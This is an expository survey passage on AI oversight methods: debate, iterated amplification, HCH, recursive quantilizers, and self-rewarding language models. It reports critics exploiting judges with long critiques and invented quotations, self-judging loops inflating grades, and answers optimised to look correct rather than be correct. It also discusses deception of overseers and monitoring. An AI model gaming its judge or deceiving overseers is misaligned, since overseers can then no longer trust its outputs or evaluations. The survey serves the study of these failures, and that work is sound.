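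The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge.

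*Research update* comes closest to directly comparing related and unrelated judges. Its debaters were copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B itself. With both judges, the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of those solutions. In the longer debates, the Llama judge got much worse after the first 50 training steps, while the Qwen judge declined later and less. The proposer's accuracy kept rising in every run.

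The judge that matched the debaters appeared safer, but it was also much better at the task, with nearly perfect verdicts at the start. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of matching the debaters from the effect of skill, and there was only one run of each kind. The harm was also unexpected, because the judge became too harsh. A judge that is a copy of the author might be expected to go easy on the author's work, but here the critic was a copy too.

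In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open models as judges. They sampled many responses and selected those that did best with the judge, rather than training the debaters. This made the proposers more accurate on programming, puzzle and formal mathematics tasks. Where selection began to favor responses that exploited the judge's mistakes, extra rounds of debate helped. The benefit therefore does not require a judge from the debaters' own model family.

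These experiments gave conflicting results about the critic. Gould and colleagues found that optimising the critic as well as the proposer added no measurable benefit, while Kenton and colleagues did no better with a fixed critic than with none. The different methods may explain this, since selecting among samples finds only behaviour the original model already produces fairly often, while training can also produce rarer behaviour.

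In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) matched each debater with a weaker judge from its own model family: Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 with the 35-billion-parameter version. In all three pairs, the judge did better with a debate than with a single adviser arguing for an answer. This advantage disappeared when the judge was below a certain level of ability. In the online discussion, a reader objected that a critic might miss the same errors as a judge from its own family, and the researchers said they would test mixed pairs. None of these experiments compared judges of equal skill from different families, which a clean test would require.

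Results with model judges may not carry over to people either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker models. The paper also proposes having several judges evaluate each debate, because a dishonest debater may be able to win by exploiting one judge's systematic errors.

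## How amplification merges the levels

A debate follows one path through an argument, whereas in the amplification scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the person sees an answer to every subquestion. The model under training supplies those answers, so the standard it learns from depends partly on its own output. The questions can still be ordered, but the same network answers them at every level.

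### An overseer who consults the agent

Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed bootstrapping contains a simple form of this arrangement. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes an AI agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur takes the actions that Hugh would rate highly. An action's rating is what Hugh would say if someone asked him "How do you rate action *a*?" instead of letting Arthur take it. The action never happens in that imagined case, so its effects cannot influence the rating.

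Hugh may consult Arthur before answering. Arthur's advice is another action, which Hugh could rate with more advice from Arthur, and so on without end. According to Arbital, a single rule covers every depth and so defines the entire regress before Arthur first acts. Similarly, the rule n! = n × (n − 1)!, together with 0! = 1, defines infinitely many values before anyone calculates one.

But the factorial rule needs its starting value. Without 0! = 1, someone could double every factorial and the rule would still hold. Likewise, Hugh's chain of questions has to reach some that he answers without help. If he always asks Arthur for a rating and repeats it, and Arthur always predicts what Hugh will say, any rating is consistent with what they both do.

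During training, the steps of the regress happen one after another. Hugh rates a random share of Arthur's proposed actions, and a model learns from those ratings to predict how he would rate the rest. Arthur is little help at first, so the early ratings are mostly Hugh's own, but he makes later ones with help from a better-trained Arthur.

### A person who consults copies of that person

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, takes the regress to its limit. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH is an acronym that contains itself. If H(q, X) is Hugh's answer to question *q* when he can put questions to X, then HCH has to satisfy

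$$\mathrm{HCH}(q) = H(q, \mathrm{HCH}) \quad \text{for every question } q$$

HCH is therefore a fixed point. Christiano thought it the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

The equation may have other solutions. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. If the machine gave that answer to every question, so would Hugh, and the equation would hold. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition unless the questions are well-founded. He added that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out.

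Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the consulting ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of him will do the same. A third commenter, Vaniver, granted that Hugh gets nowhere if he passes questions on unchanged, but suggested that he answer what he can and split up the rest. If Hugh is asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would be enough and send each to a copy. The copy working on the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and a copy further down might prove one of those directly. Lemmas can also depend on each other in a circle. To catch this, each copy can pass down the list of questions that led to its own, and a copy that finds its question already on the list can report that it made no progress.

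Kennaway suggested a stricter rule, under which Hugh would ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense and do the rest of the work himself. This is the rank condition, with size as the rank, so every chain of consultation ends and each question gets exactly one answer. But Kennaway doubted that this gained anything, since at best Hugh would get the answer he would have reached alone, only faster.

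Being faster could be enough for oversight. In a tree that cousin_it proposed, each person has one day, can ask ten questions, and belongs to one of ten levels. A full tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, which is more than Hugh could do unaided. It is less clear that all those days would produce anything useful. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity if its members could also pass along pointers to material without reading it all. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

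That disagreement is about whether hard thinking divides into short pieces, and some hard thinking probably doesn't. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives translation as a tricky case, because people have little explicit knowledge of how they translate. At some point they may have to rely on a statistical regularity that they can't break down further. A judgement that ends there rests on that regularity rather than on another verdict, but nobody can inspect the reasons for it.

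### Budgets

A budget makes the consulting stop without anyone having to compare question sizes. Ought, a research organisation that studied how people divide up tasks, describes such a budget in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker has 15 minutes per call and a limit of *n* calls for the whole task. She decides how much of her remaining budget each subquestion may use, and whatever it uses comes off her total. HCH is the limiting case where *n* is unbounded.

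The remaining budget can serve as the rank if each subquestion gets a smaller budget than the question it came from. Judging a question with nine calls left is then separate from judging the same question with eight calls left, so the first judgement can draw on the second without a loop.

A call budget guarantees an answer, but the answer may be worthless. If every copy passes the question on unchanged, the last one has to guess, and the others return that guess. For some questions, such as versions of the liar sentence, the correct answer keeps changing as the budget grows. Suppose the question is "Would a copy with one call fewer answer no to this?", and a copy with no calls left says no by default. With one call the correct answer is yes, with two it is no, and with three it is yes again.

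Mistakes are a more ordinary problem. Ought points out that an error by the top worker spoils the whole answer, and that an error lower down can too if the workers who use the result are careless. The chance that at least one call fails grows with the number of calls. Zhu's FAQ adds that a group can go wrong even when each member means well. For example, agents trying to raise YouTube's revenue might propose increasing the number of views, and other agents might achieve this by counting every view three times.

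In a later version, strong HCH, the copies can also talk to one another directly and share a memory. Two copies could then each wait for the other's conclusion, just as Dean's and Nixon's claims each depended on the other. Ought keeps such conversations in order by having each message create a new version of the copy that receives it, leaving the old version unchanged. Each reply then depends only on versions that already exist.

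### One network at every level

Nobody can run HCH, which needs perfect copies of a person and an endless tree of them. Iterated amplification and distillation tries to approximate it by training. Christiano and colleagues call the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for a person H working with several copies of X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a question with X's help, by choosing a subquestion, reading X's answer, repeating this a fixed number of times and then giving a final answer. The system records every choice H makes.
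2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those choices.
3. H′ takes H's place and, together with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, in one step. This is the distillation.

The levels merge between the third process and the fourth, because the network that supplied the subanswers is then trained on the result. HCH has a separate copy for every question in the tree, whereas here a single set of weights answers all of them. This is a training loop in which no answer depends on itself, because X gives its subanswers before the update they lead to. But the loop has no finished lower model that someone could check before building on it, and the induction over agents in recursive reward modelling requires one.

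People also do less of the work than the notation suggests. H′ stands in for the person in producing X's training data, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated X could eventually help choose the subquestions and combine the answers. They compare the method to AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose network learns to imitate the result of its own search. AlphaZero has an external objective, because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas the objective in amplification exists only in how the person combines the subanswers.

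Amplification can provide both a model's training data and its oversight. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a scheme in which a model M learns to imitate Amp(M), a person with access to M, and Amp(M) also oversees M whenever the target model changes. M is then part of the system that judges it. The person adds something that M lacks, but M will not point out flaws to the person that it cannot recognise.

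### Questions that shrink and a question that doesn't

The experiments by Christiano and colleagues used five small computational puzzles. In one, a rule maps each of 64 items to an item in the same set, and the question is where an item ends up after *k* applications of the rule. A question about four applications splits into two questions about two applications each. Questions about a single application are *primitive questions*, which the system answers correctly without consulting X.

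X starts by answering at random. Questions about two or three applications need only primitive answers, so the amplified system gets them right from the start and X learns them. The system can then use those answers to handle questions about four to seven applications, and after three more doublings X can answer questions about 32 to 63. The network is the same throughout, but the questions remain strictly ranked and every chain of questions ends in a fact.

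Accuracy fell slightly with each level of depth, because the amplified system needs several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. The loss could be large on a harder task. Suppose X learns each answer correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, and every question above the lowest depth needs two subanswers. An answer at the fifth depth then depends on 31 learned answers, including itself, and all of them are right only 73% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, they are all right 97% of the time.

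The shortest-path puzzle is stranger because the procedure for answering one of its questions starts by giving X that same question. X is given a network of 64 points joined by one-way links, and the question is which point comes first on the shortest route from *x* to *y*. After X answers, the procedure gets a second candidate by either querying X again or picking a random neighbour of *x*. If both candidates are neighbours of *x*, it queries X for their distances to *y* and returns the nearer one.

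Kennaway's condition fails here, since X's answer to a question helps to set the target for X's answer to the same question. X still learned the task, because the random neighbours supply candidates that X did not choose, and a direct test identifies any point one link away from the destination. Once X knows those points, it can find the ones two links away, and it learns correct distances progressively further out. If both candidates always came from X, a wrong first step that X gave consistently would persist in every round.

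X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a network trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of the decompositions, while the other network needed tens of millions of correct answers. The conditions were favourable for a loop, though, because the primitive answers were never wrong and a fixed program took the person's place. This setup did not test whether people can divide up messy real tasks.

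### Older copies as helpers

Developers can choose which copy of the model acts as the helper. Christiano and colleagues used a running average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training data instead of the current X. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable, and it did not slow learning much. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns partly from its own estimates, uses a slower-changing copy of the network for the same reason.

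In a stricter method, developers freeze the helper while they train a new model, and the new model becomes the helper only when its training is finished. This restores separate levels. The first model learns from the person alone, the second from the person with the first model's help, and so on. Developers can test each model before relying on it and go back to the previous one if the new one is worse. This method is slower, since the puzzle with 64 items would take five rounds of training to reach 32 applications.

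Freezing the helper doesn't stop its faults from passing to the next model, which learns from answers the helper shaped. If training converges, so that successive models give the same answers, an old copy is no different from the current one. Using an older copy can make training approach a fixed point more steadily, but it doesn't change what that fixed point is.

Even so, Zhu's FAQ gives a reason to trust the judge. It describes the procedure as two steps forward and one step back, because the new model should be stronger than the helper but much weaker than the team of helpers that judges it. The team's greater ability is less useful against a blind spot that all the copies on the team share.

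### What a small bias does over many rounds

Amplification can magnify a small bias in the same way as a judge that keeps consulting its own earlier score. Suppose the person and the helper score the same kind of work in every round, the model learns their score, and the new model helps in the next round. Independent human checking of the true quality *q* supplies a share *a* of each new score, and the rest comes from a helper that repeats the last score *t* plus a small bias *b*:

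$$t' = aq + (1-a)(t+b)$$

As before, the lasting error is b(1 − a)/a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the score settles 0.20 above the true quality, four times the helper's bias. With a = 0.5, it settles only 0.05 above. If the true quality is 0.60 and the first score is exactly right, the scores develop like this:

| Round | Score with 20% independent checking | Score with 50% independent checking |
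|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.672 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 0.734 | 0.648 |
| 10 | 0.779 | 0.650 |
| Final value | 0.800 | 0.650 |

The left-hand column never rises by more than 0.04 in a round, and the rises get smaller, so someone watching the scores might mistake this for healthy convergence. A frozen helper produces the same numbers, one for each finished model. Stopping after two models would limit the error to about 0.07, but it would also lose any ability the later rounds would have added.

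The calculation doesn't fit every use of amplification. In the puzzle with 64 items, the helper answers a smaller question than the one being asked, and the smallest questions have exact answers, so more training removes errors instead of accumulating them. The calculation fits better where the helper's overall impression can become the final judgment unchanged, for example when a person asks a copy of the model whether a research report is convincing.

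A sensible overseer would concentrate human checking where the helper is biased instead of spreading it evenly. Suppose the helper is biased on only 40% of the work. If checking supplies 20% of every score, the error on that part is 0.20. Moving all the checking to the biased part raises its share of each score there to half and cuts the error to 0.05, for the same total effort. Some checks still have to be random, because the rest of the work would otherwise get none, and even a slight, unsuspected bias there would keep building up.

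Aiming also requires a sign of where the errors are. Zhu's FAQ proposes training every agent to ask its overseer whenever it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. The FAQ offers this as the remedy for distortion, after conceding that instructions passed down through a hundred well-meaning assistants would normally arrive badly garbled. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues gives the idea some support, since human votes improved accuracy when people handled the sentences on which the AI was least confident. However, the overseer would not learn of mistakes this way when the agent was confident it was right.

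The FAQ also proposes rare but very thorough random audits, with severe penalties for any sign of subversion. If audits catch one deception in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain for the model to lose on average by deceiving. This can deter a model that would otherwise deceive its overseer, but only if the auditors, which are mostly copies of the model's predecessor, recognise the deception when they see it.

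Finally, the formula treats the human check as correct, which it may not be on the fuzzy research tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. If people overrate the work by *h*, the resting score becomes

$$t = q + h + \frac{(1-a)\,b}{a}$$

More human checking reduces the last term but not *h*. With *h* = 0.10 and the helper's bias as before, raising human checking from 20% to 50% cuts the total error from 0.30 to 0.15, and even checking everything by hand would leave an error of 0.10.

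## Whether the top judge should itself be open to judgement

The error *h* in the last formula persists because nothing in the arrangement corrects the people at the top. A learned model at the top would have the same problem. In 2020 Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that every part of a learning system should be open to correction, including the part that judges the rest.

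### The case against an unjudged top

Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) starts with language. Children learn correct usage from people who make mistakes and from rules that have exceptions, and no speaker or book is right every time. Nearly everyone learns it anyway, and some pupils end up writing better than their teachers. Demski wanted AI systems to learn how to behave in much the same way. His argument has six steps:

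1. *No feedback is perfect.* People mislabel examples, give bad instructions and say "weird" when they mean "bad".
2. *No scoring rule is perfect.* Whether developers write the rule or train a model to learn it, a system that pursues high scores hard enough will find the places where the rule is wrong.
3. *Moving up a level does not cure this.* Developers can have a system learn what people value, but then they need a rule for how to learn values. The system could learn that too, under yet another rule. Each move gains something and adds a new rule to get wrong.
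4. *Some faults are in the reasoning.* A system may manipulate its users while giving answers that look fine, so people have to be able to object to how it reached them.
5. *A separate judging level escapes those objections.* If level 1 produces answers and level 2 uses people's objections to adjust level 1, nothing corrects bad reasoning in level 2.
6. *Feedback must therefore reach the whole process*, including every part that can adapt its behaviour.

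Demski calls this *whole-process feedback*. When a reader asked for evidence for the fourth step, Demski had no citation but argued that feedback on answers alone favours a system that treats the ratings as the goal, because the most accurate way to predict a rating is to predict what the rater will enter.

The second step is weakest for crisp tasks. Mathematicians are happy for a system to satisfy a proof checker by any means it can find, as long as it is proving the right statement. The fifth step applies to a top level that learns. A fixed program can't pick up bad habits of reasoning, but on a fuzzy task its rule will contain mistakes, and those will last too. The argument shows that any faults in a top judge will last, but not that a given top judge has faults.

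A system that can revise its top judge may do so in its own favour, which is close to reward tampering. Demski accepted that a system allowed to judge itself could reinterpret people's feedback for bad ends, but he hoped that one that started out well enough would use the feedback to improve.

### Feedback about the part that judges

Under stratification, a judgement can only be about levels below its own, but whole-process feedback requires judgements about whatever does the judging. People could make these judgements from outside the system without creating a loop, but they can't inspect every piece of reasoning. Demski therefore wants the system to extend people's objections to cases they have never seen, which requires it to judge the kind of reasoning it uses itself.

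Ordinary probability doesn't automatically count the rejection of one hypothesis against others with the same origin. Suppose a system assigns four hypotheses a probability of 25% each, and two of them share a suspect origin. If a person rules out one of those two, the other three rise to about 33% each, including the remaining suspect. To lower that one's probability instead, the system needs a judgement about which kinds of hypothesis to distrust. If a separate component makes that judgement, that component is a new top level that nobody judges.

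Without a separate component, hypotheses have to rate one another and themselves. Demski pointed out that the system's trust in a hypothesis can then depend on its trust in that same hypothesis, which is a content loop. He was replying to a reader who had suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. The reader thought the problem could be solved but saw a risk that the component would remove its own ability to make further good changes.

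Demski also wants lessons from one level to apply at the others, because people can comment on only a few levels. For example, if people rate work more harshly just before lunch, a system should give those ratings less weight whether they concern a paper, a review or a grade given to a review. Warnings about manipulation should also apply at every level. Demski told another reader that a system can do this without sorting its thoughts into levels, as long as it accepts every kind of feedback, whether about an answer, about what makes an answer good or about how to learn what makes answers good.

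One commenter on *Learning Normativity* proposed that a person give feedback on a model's reasoning with help from an earlier version of the model, which would act much like the older helpers in amplification. The feedback could then cover the parts of the model that judge, and no verdict would be an input to itself. Feedback on the whole process therefore conflicts with giving one judge a permanent top role, but it is compatible with ranking each individual judgement.

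### Choosing from the better options

Demski's own construction uses *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015 as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer needs a scoring rule, a fraction *q*, and a distribution of options that people think are safe, such as the plans a person might make. It ranks the options by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from it at random.

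If an option drawn from the safe distribution has a probability *c* of being catastrophic, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{c}{q}$$

If ten of ten million equally likely plans are catastrophic, *c* is one in a million. With *q* = 1%, the quantilizer keeps 100,000 plans. In the worst case, all ten catastrophic plans are among them, and the risk is one in 10,000. A system that always took the top-scoring plan might choose a catastrophic one every time. The bound holds however bad the scoring rule is, which suits someone who believes that no scoring rule is perfect.

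The distribution assumed to be safe must actually be safe, though, and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a distribution would come from. Lowering *q* appears to improve performance but also raises the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

### A tree in which nothing judges itself

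*Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020) applies the method to whole question-answering systems. Each system can answer ordinary questions, and can also propose a safe distribution of systems and a rule for scoring them. The rounds go like this:

1. People supply the first distribution and the first scoring rule, which takes their feedback literally. A quantilizer uses these to select systems.
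2. The procedure draws two of the selected systems independently. One proposes a safe distribution of new systems, and the other proposes a scoring rule.
3. A quantilizer uses the two proposals to select a new system.
4. The procedure repeats the second and third steps, using the systems from each round to select those of the next, until another round changes nothing.

Every system after the first round has two parents, up to four grandparents and so on, so the systems form a tree. Each system's judge comes from a separate branch, so no system judges itself. The round number can serve as a rank, which makes the construction stratified even though every type of system is open to judgement. Unlike HCH, the tree does not have a person at each node, so the systems can improve on human ways of judging.

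Demski's first version, in *Learning Normativity*, reintroduced a top level that was not itself judged, because people could judge the starting systems only by the tree's output. A malign starting system could select successors that looked harmless but contained subtle bugs, and then disappear from later rounds, leaving nothing for the feedback to act on. In the second version, people also examine how systems work and label them as good or bad, and the systems learn to label others. An objection to one verdict helps select the next systems and also serves as an example of how to judge verdicts. Some parts of the method are still not judged within the tree, including the first scoring rule and the quantilizing procedure itself.

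The meaning of "independent" here depends on how the tree is built. In the ideal version, two branches make separate draws, but both start with the same distribution and scoring rule from people. In the practical version, a model learns to imitate the output of each round, much as in distillation, and both parents of a new system are drawn from that one learned distribution. The draws are statistically independent because, once the distribution is known, knowing the first system doesn't help predict the second.

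Drawing a judge at random is still better than self-judgement. If 30% of the systems overlook a certain flaw, a randomly drawn judge overlooks it 30% of the time, while an author with that blind spot would overlook it every time. But if 95% of the systems share the blind spot, a random judge hardly helps.

### Three rounds are enough to lose the bound

Demski raised a more basic objection in the same post. One round of quantilizing can multiply the risk by 1/*q*, and the next round may start from a distribution that already carries the higher risk. After *n* naive rounds the bound is

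$$\frac{c}{q^n}$$

With *c* at one in a million and *q* at 1%, the bound reaches 1 in the third round. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, since no probability can be above 1, but it doesn't mean that catastrophe is certain.

His possible repair relies on each round producing better judges. If they recognise dangers that the previous round could only hedge against, the risk might fall from round to round quickly enough for the total to stay small. In a later comment he suggested requiring each new system to halve the chance of catastrophe. Applied to the risk of each round, that would give these figures:

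| Round | Naive bound | Risk in this round if it halves each time | Total risk so far with halving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.005% | 0.015% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.0025% | 0.0175% |
| Without end | no useful bound | approaches 0 | at most 0.02% |

Halving is a demanding requirement. The second round could inherit a catastrophe probability of one in 10,000, but would have to start from one in two million to meet the requirement. The better judges would have to remove 99.5% of the inherited risk, and do the same again in every later round. Demski didn't know how to show that they would. The earlier systems would also estimate the risk, so one bad estimate could allow a catastrophe.

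The safe distribution may not be good enough for even a single round. If only one system in a billion is both capable and well-intentioned, *q* has to be about one in a billion to find it. The bound is then useless unless catastrophic systems are even rarer. Demski thought they were probably more common, because many coherent sets of values differ from the intended one.

He later proposed starting with a system that already behaves well and sampling small changes to it, which requires only that catastrophic changes be rare among the small ones. But "small" is hard to define. A changed system might give nearly all the same answers today but prefer a scoring rule that leads its successors to reverse their values. Checking for this means comparing the systems' successors as well as their answers, and the sampling gets harder with each further generation.

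### Drifting out of a good region

The bound concerns the worst case, but Demski also worried about ordinary bad luck. A poor scoring rule can select a poor system, which then supplies a poor rule or distribution to the next round. He described good starting points as lying in a *basin of attraction*, a region from which repeated improvement leads to a good result. From a starting point outside the basin, the same procedure can lead just as steadily to a different result.

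A simplified calculation shows how sharp the edge might be. Let *p* be the share of bad systems in one round, and let *s* be the chance that one bad parent spoils the new system when the other parent is good. Two bad parents always spoil it, and two good ones never do. The share in the next round is

$$p' = p^2 + 2sp(1-p)$$

The share of bad systems, *p*, shrinks if *s* is below one half and grows if *s* is above it. If *p* starts at 1%, after ten rounds it falls to about one in a million with *s* = 0.2, but rises to 62% with *s* = 0.8. If every system has the fault at the start, *p* stays at 1 whatever *s* is, so independent draws cannot remove a fault that the whole distribution shares.

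Drift is harder to prevent because people can't supply all their feedback before the first round. After many rounds with little feedback, a system may have settled on an interpretation of it, and may dismiss later objections as mistakes. Demski's ideal remedy was to restart training whenever new feedback arrives, so that the very first scoring rule reflects every objection, but he conceded that constant restarts would be impractical.

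A commenter compared the problem to evolution, where an organism can change only so much in one generation but a lineage can end up almost anywhere. Another reader doubted that the fixed point of such a process offers much unless the starting point is already benign "in a quite strong sense".

### Whether learning has to go all the way up

In his Alignment Newsletter summary, Rohin Shah questioned whether people could give good feedback about reasoning at arbitrarily high levels, since people thinking abstractly often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also doubted that learning at every level was necessary. A system that adequately understood how to be helpful, or how to be *corrigible* (open to correction), would probably be fine even if it interpreted feedback imperfectly.

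Demski replied that the system should be able to use feedback at any level, but that people needn't supply it at every level. Shah asked what use this ability would be if the feedback never came, and whether five levels would be enough if people couldn't say anything useful above level 5. Demski answered that it depended on why they couldn't. If they only lacked the working memory, the system should try to reason as they would with more of it, provided that they would regard people with more working memory as better reasoners. This gives the higher levels something to learn, but the system has to work out for itself what those better reasoners would say.

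They disagreed more deeply about the range of ability over which a safety method must work. Shah didn't expect to find one that would work at every level, and preferred methods whose failures people could notice and fix before going further. One example was a system that acts only in approved kinds of situation and otherwise falls back on a safe default, while developers approve more situations over time. He also pointed out that training with a simple, slightly wrong rule for interpreting feedback can produce a model that interprets instructions more carefully than the rule prescribes.

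Demski thought a system even slightly more capable than any human could do serious harm if its values were somewhat wrong. He also thought developers might underestimate such a system. GPT-3, for example, could imitate many different people, so its performance in any one role could understate its abilities. Shah agreed that his approach fails if a system can hide a problem until it's too late to fix. But he expected developers to test a model's decisions and inspect its reasoning throughout training, and he thought the tools for this could keep working through large increases in computing power.

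The answer depends on whether people will notice a failure at the top level while they can still correct it. If they will, a fixed top level that they revise between generations of models may be enough, since they judge the top level whenever they revise it. Demski's argument then applies mainly to the time between revisions. If they won't notice in time, the system needs some way to correct its own judging, and the recursive quantilizer doesn't yet provide one that anybody can trust.

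### Fixed tops and self-trust

Recent self-improving systems mostly keep their judges fixed. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that can rewrite all its code, including how it learns, but its score comes from outside, for example from mathematical problems with known answers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes three nested levels of improvement. The outermost agent revises the policy that controls the other two but "is not itself revised", and the evaluator and the gate for releasing new versions are also protected. By Demski's argument, faults in these parts would persist. But the system can't loosen its own tests, and its developers can still change the protected parts by hand.

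*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that the regress of evaluators should end in a top level that doesn't reason at all. A monitor that relies on the same computing capacity it is checking can't reliably report that the capacity has failed. The paper proposes a direct interrupt, built into the architecture, that halts the system without deliberation. This could catch an overload, as a fuse does. It is less useful against a plausible but mistaken review, because someone would have to specify its trigger in advance.

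There has been less progress on quantilizers themselves. Training one is still an open problem, as a participant in a Forethought newsletter discussion remarked. Demski had already suspected in *Recursive Quantilizers II* that they were the wrong starting point, partly because the picture of good reasoning has to be rebuilt in each round from the previous round's principles.

Demski has since proposed a simpler requirement called *complete feedback*, under which a trainer can give feedback on any hypothesis in the system. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't meet this requirement because trainers give feedback only through rewards, which can't rule out the hypothesis that whatever earns a reward is good. He considers complete feedback necessary but not sufficient for safety, since trainers would still have to recognise manipulative hypotheses and teach the system which feedback is legitimate.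 He left open how to stop a system from ignoring feedback it wrongly considers corrupt without also giving it a reason to manipulate people.

Demski's current work starts with an agent's trust in itself. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he describes the *tiling* problem, the problem of determining when an agent that can modify itself will preserve a given property, such as a safety rule, in its successors. The profile *Abram Demski*, from the research-training programme MATS, presents self-trust as the simpler but already difficult case of one agent trusting another. It also describes a related project that models human scientific and philosophical progress as one idealised reasoner and AI progress as another. The aim is to find when one should trust the other.

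## Training one model as both author and judge

Most self-improving systems keep their judge fixed, but since 2024 several groups have trained the judge along with the author, often in the same network. They did so because a frozen reward model is limited by the human comparisons it learned from and does not improve along with the author it judges.

### One model that answers and grades

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, and produced a series of models, each trained on the previous one's grades:

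1. The base model learns from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of grading, all of which agree with human rankings. This gives model M₁.
2. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
3. M₁ writes four answers to each prompt.
4. M₁ grades each answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and takes the average.
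5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. A tie produces no pair.
6. Training makes the winning answers more likely and the losing ones less likely, which gives M₂.
7. M₂ takes M₁'s place in steps 3 to 6, which gives M₃.

This is a training loop in which author and judge share weights, and human judgement of answers enters only in the first step.

GPT-4 preferred M₃'s answers to those of a model trained only on the human-written answers in 62.5% of comparisons, and preferred the other model's in 9.8%. M₃ also graded better than M₁, agreeing with human rankings of two answers 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. The human grading examples had a much larger effect, since agreement was 65.1% without them. The average answer more than doubled in length between M₁ and M₃, which may have helped M₃ win. The method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran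 only three rounds and left open whether a model would learn to exploit its own grading.

### Grading the grades

The self-rewarding loop trains the model to answer but does not directly train it to grade. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a meta-judge, which grades the judgements, and used one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as author, judge and meta-judge. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. It then took the answer whose grades varied most, compared the judgements of that answer in pairs, and decided which in each pair followed the rubric better. The best and worst judgements became a training pair, as did the best and worst answers.

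Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%.

The third role, the meta-judge, is formally a new level because it judges only finished grades. But it has the same weights as the judge, and it reads nothing the judge hadn't already read except the two judgements. It can catch a slip in one judgement but is poorly equipped to notice a mistake that all 11 judgements share.

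Training then made both roles worse. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also increasingly favoured whichever judgement it read first. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. A small bias towards generosity had compounded, much as a helper's bias does in amplification. The last two rounds trained the model only on pairs of answers, and the judge had improved little at grading answers other than its own.

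There is a proof that self-rewarding can work, but it concerns a simpler reward. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the model never grades anything. Its reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

This reward favours whichever answer the model gives a higher probability. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, training strengthens the wrong answer. The loop therefore helps only where the answers the model rates as more probable tend to be correct.

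### Wrong answers that look right

A judge with no reference answer is in a similar position, because it can easily assess whether an answer looks right instead of whether it is right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such verdicts. Zhou used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with one correct number each. In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, accepted or rejected each one, and learned to prefer the accepted answers. Zhou checked the answers against the correct numbers only for auditing, and neither the judge nor the training had access to the results.

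On 1,319 new problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. These are averages over three runs of two rounds each. In a longer test of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy did not change.

Zhou made the author reply in a fixed format without reasoning first, so that it would make many mistakes on a task the judge could handle. Qwen3 models got between 76% and 88% of comparable problems right when allowed to reason.

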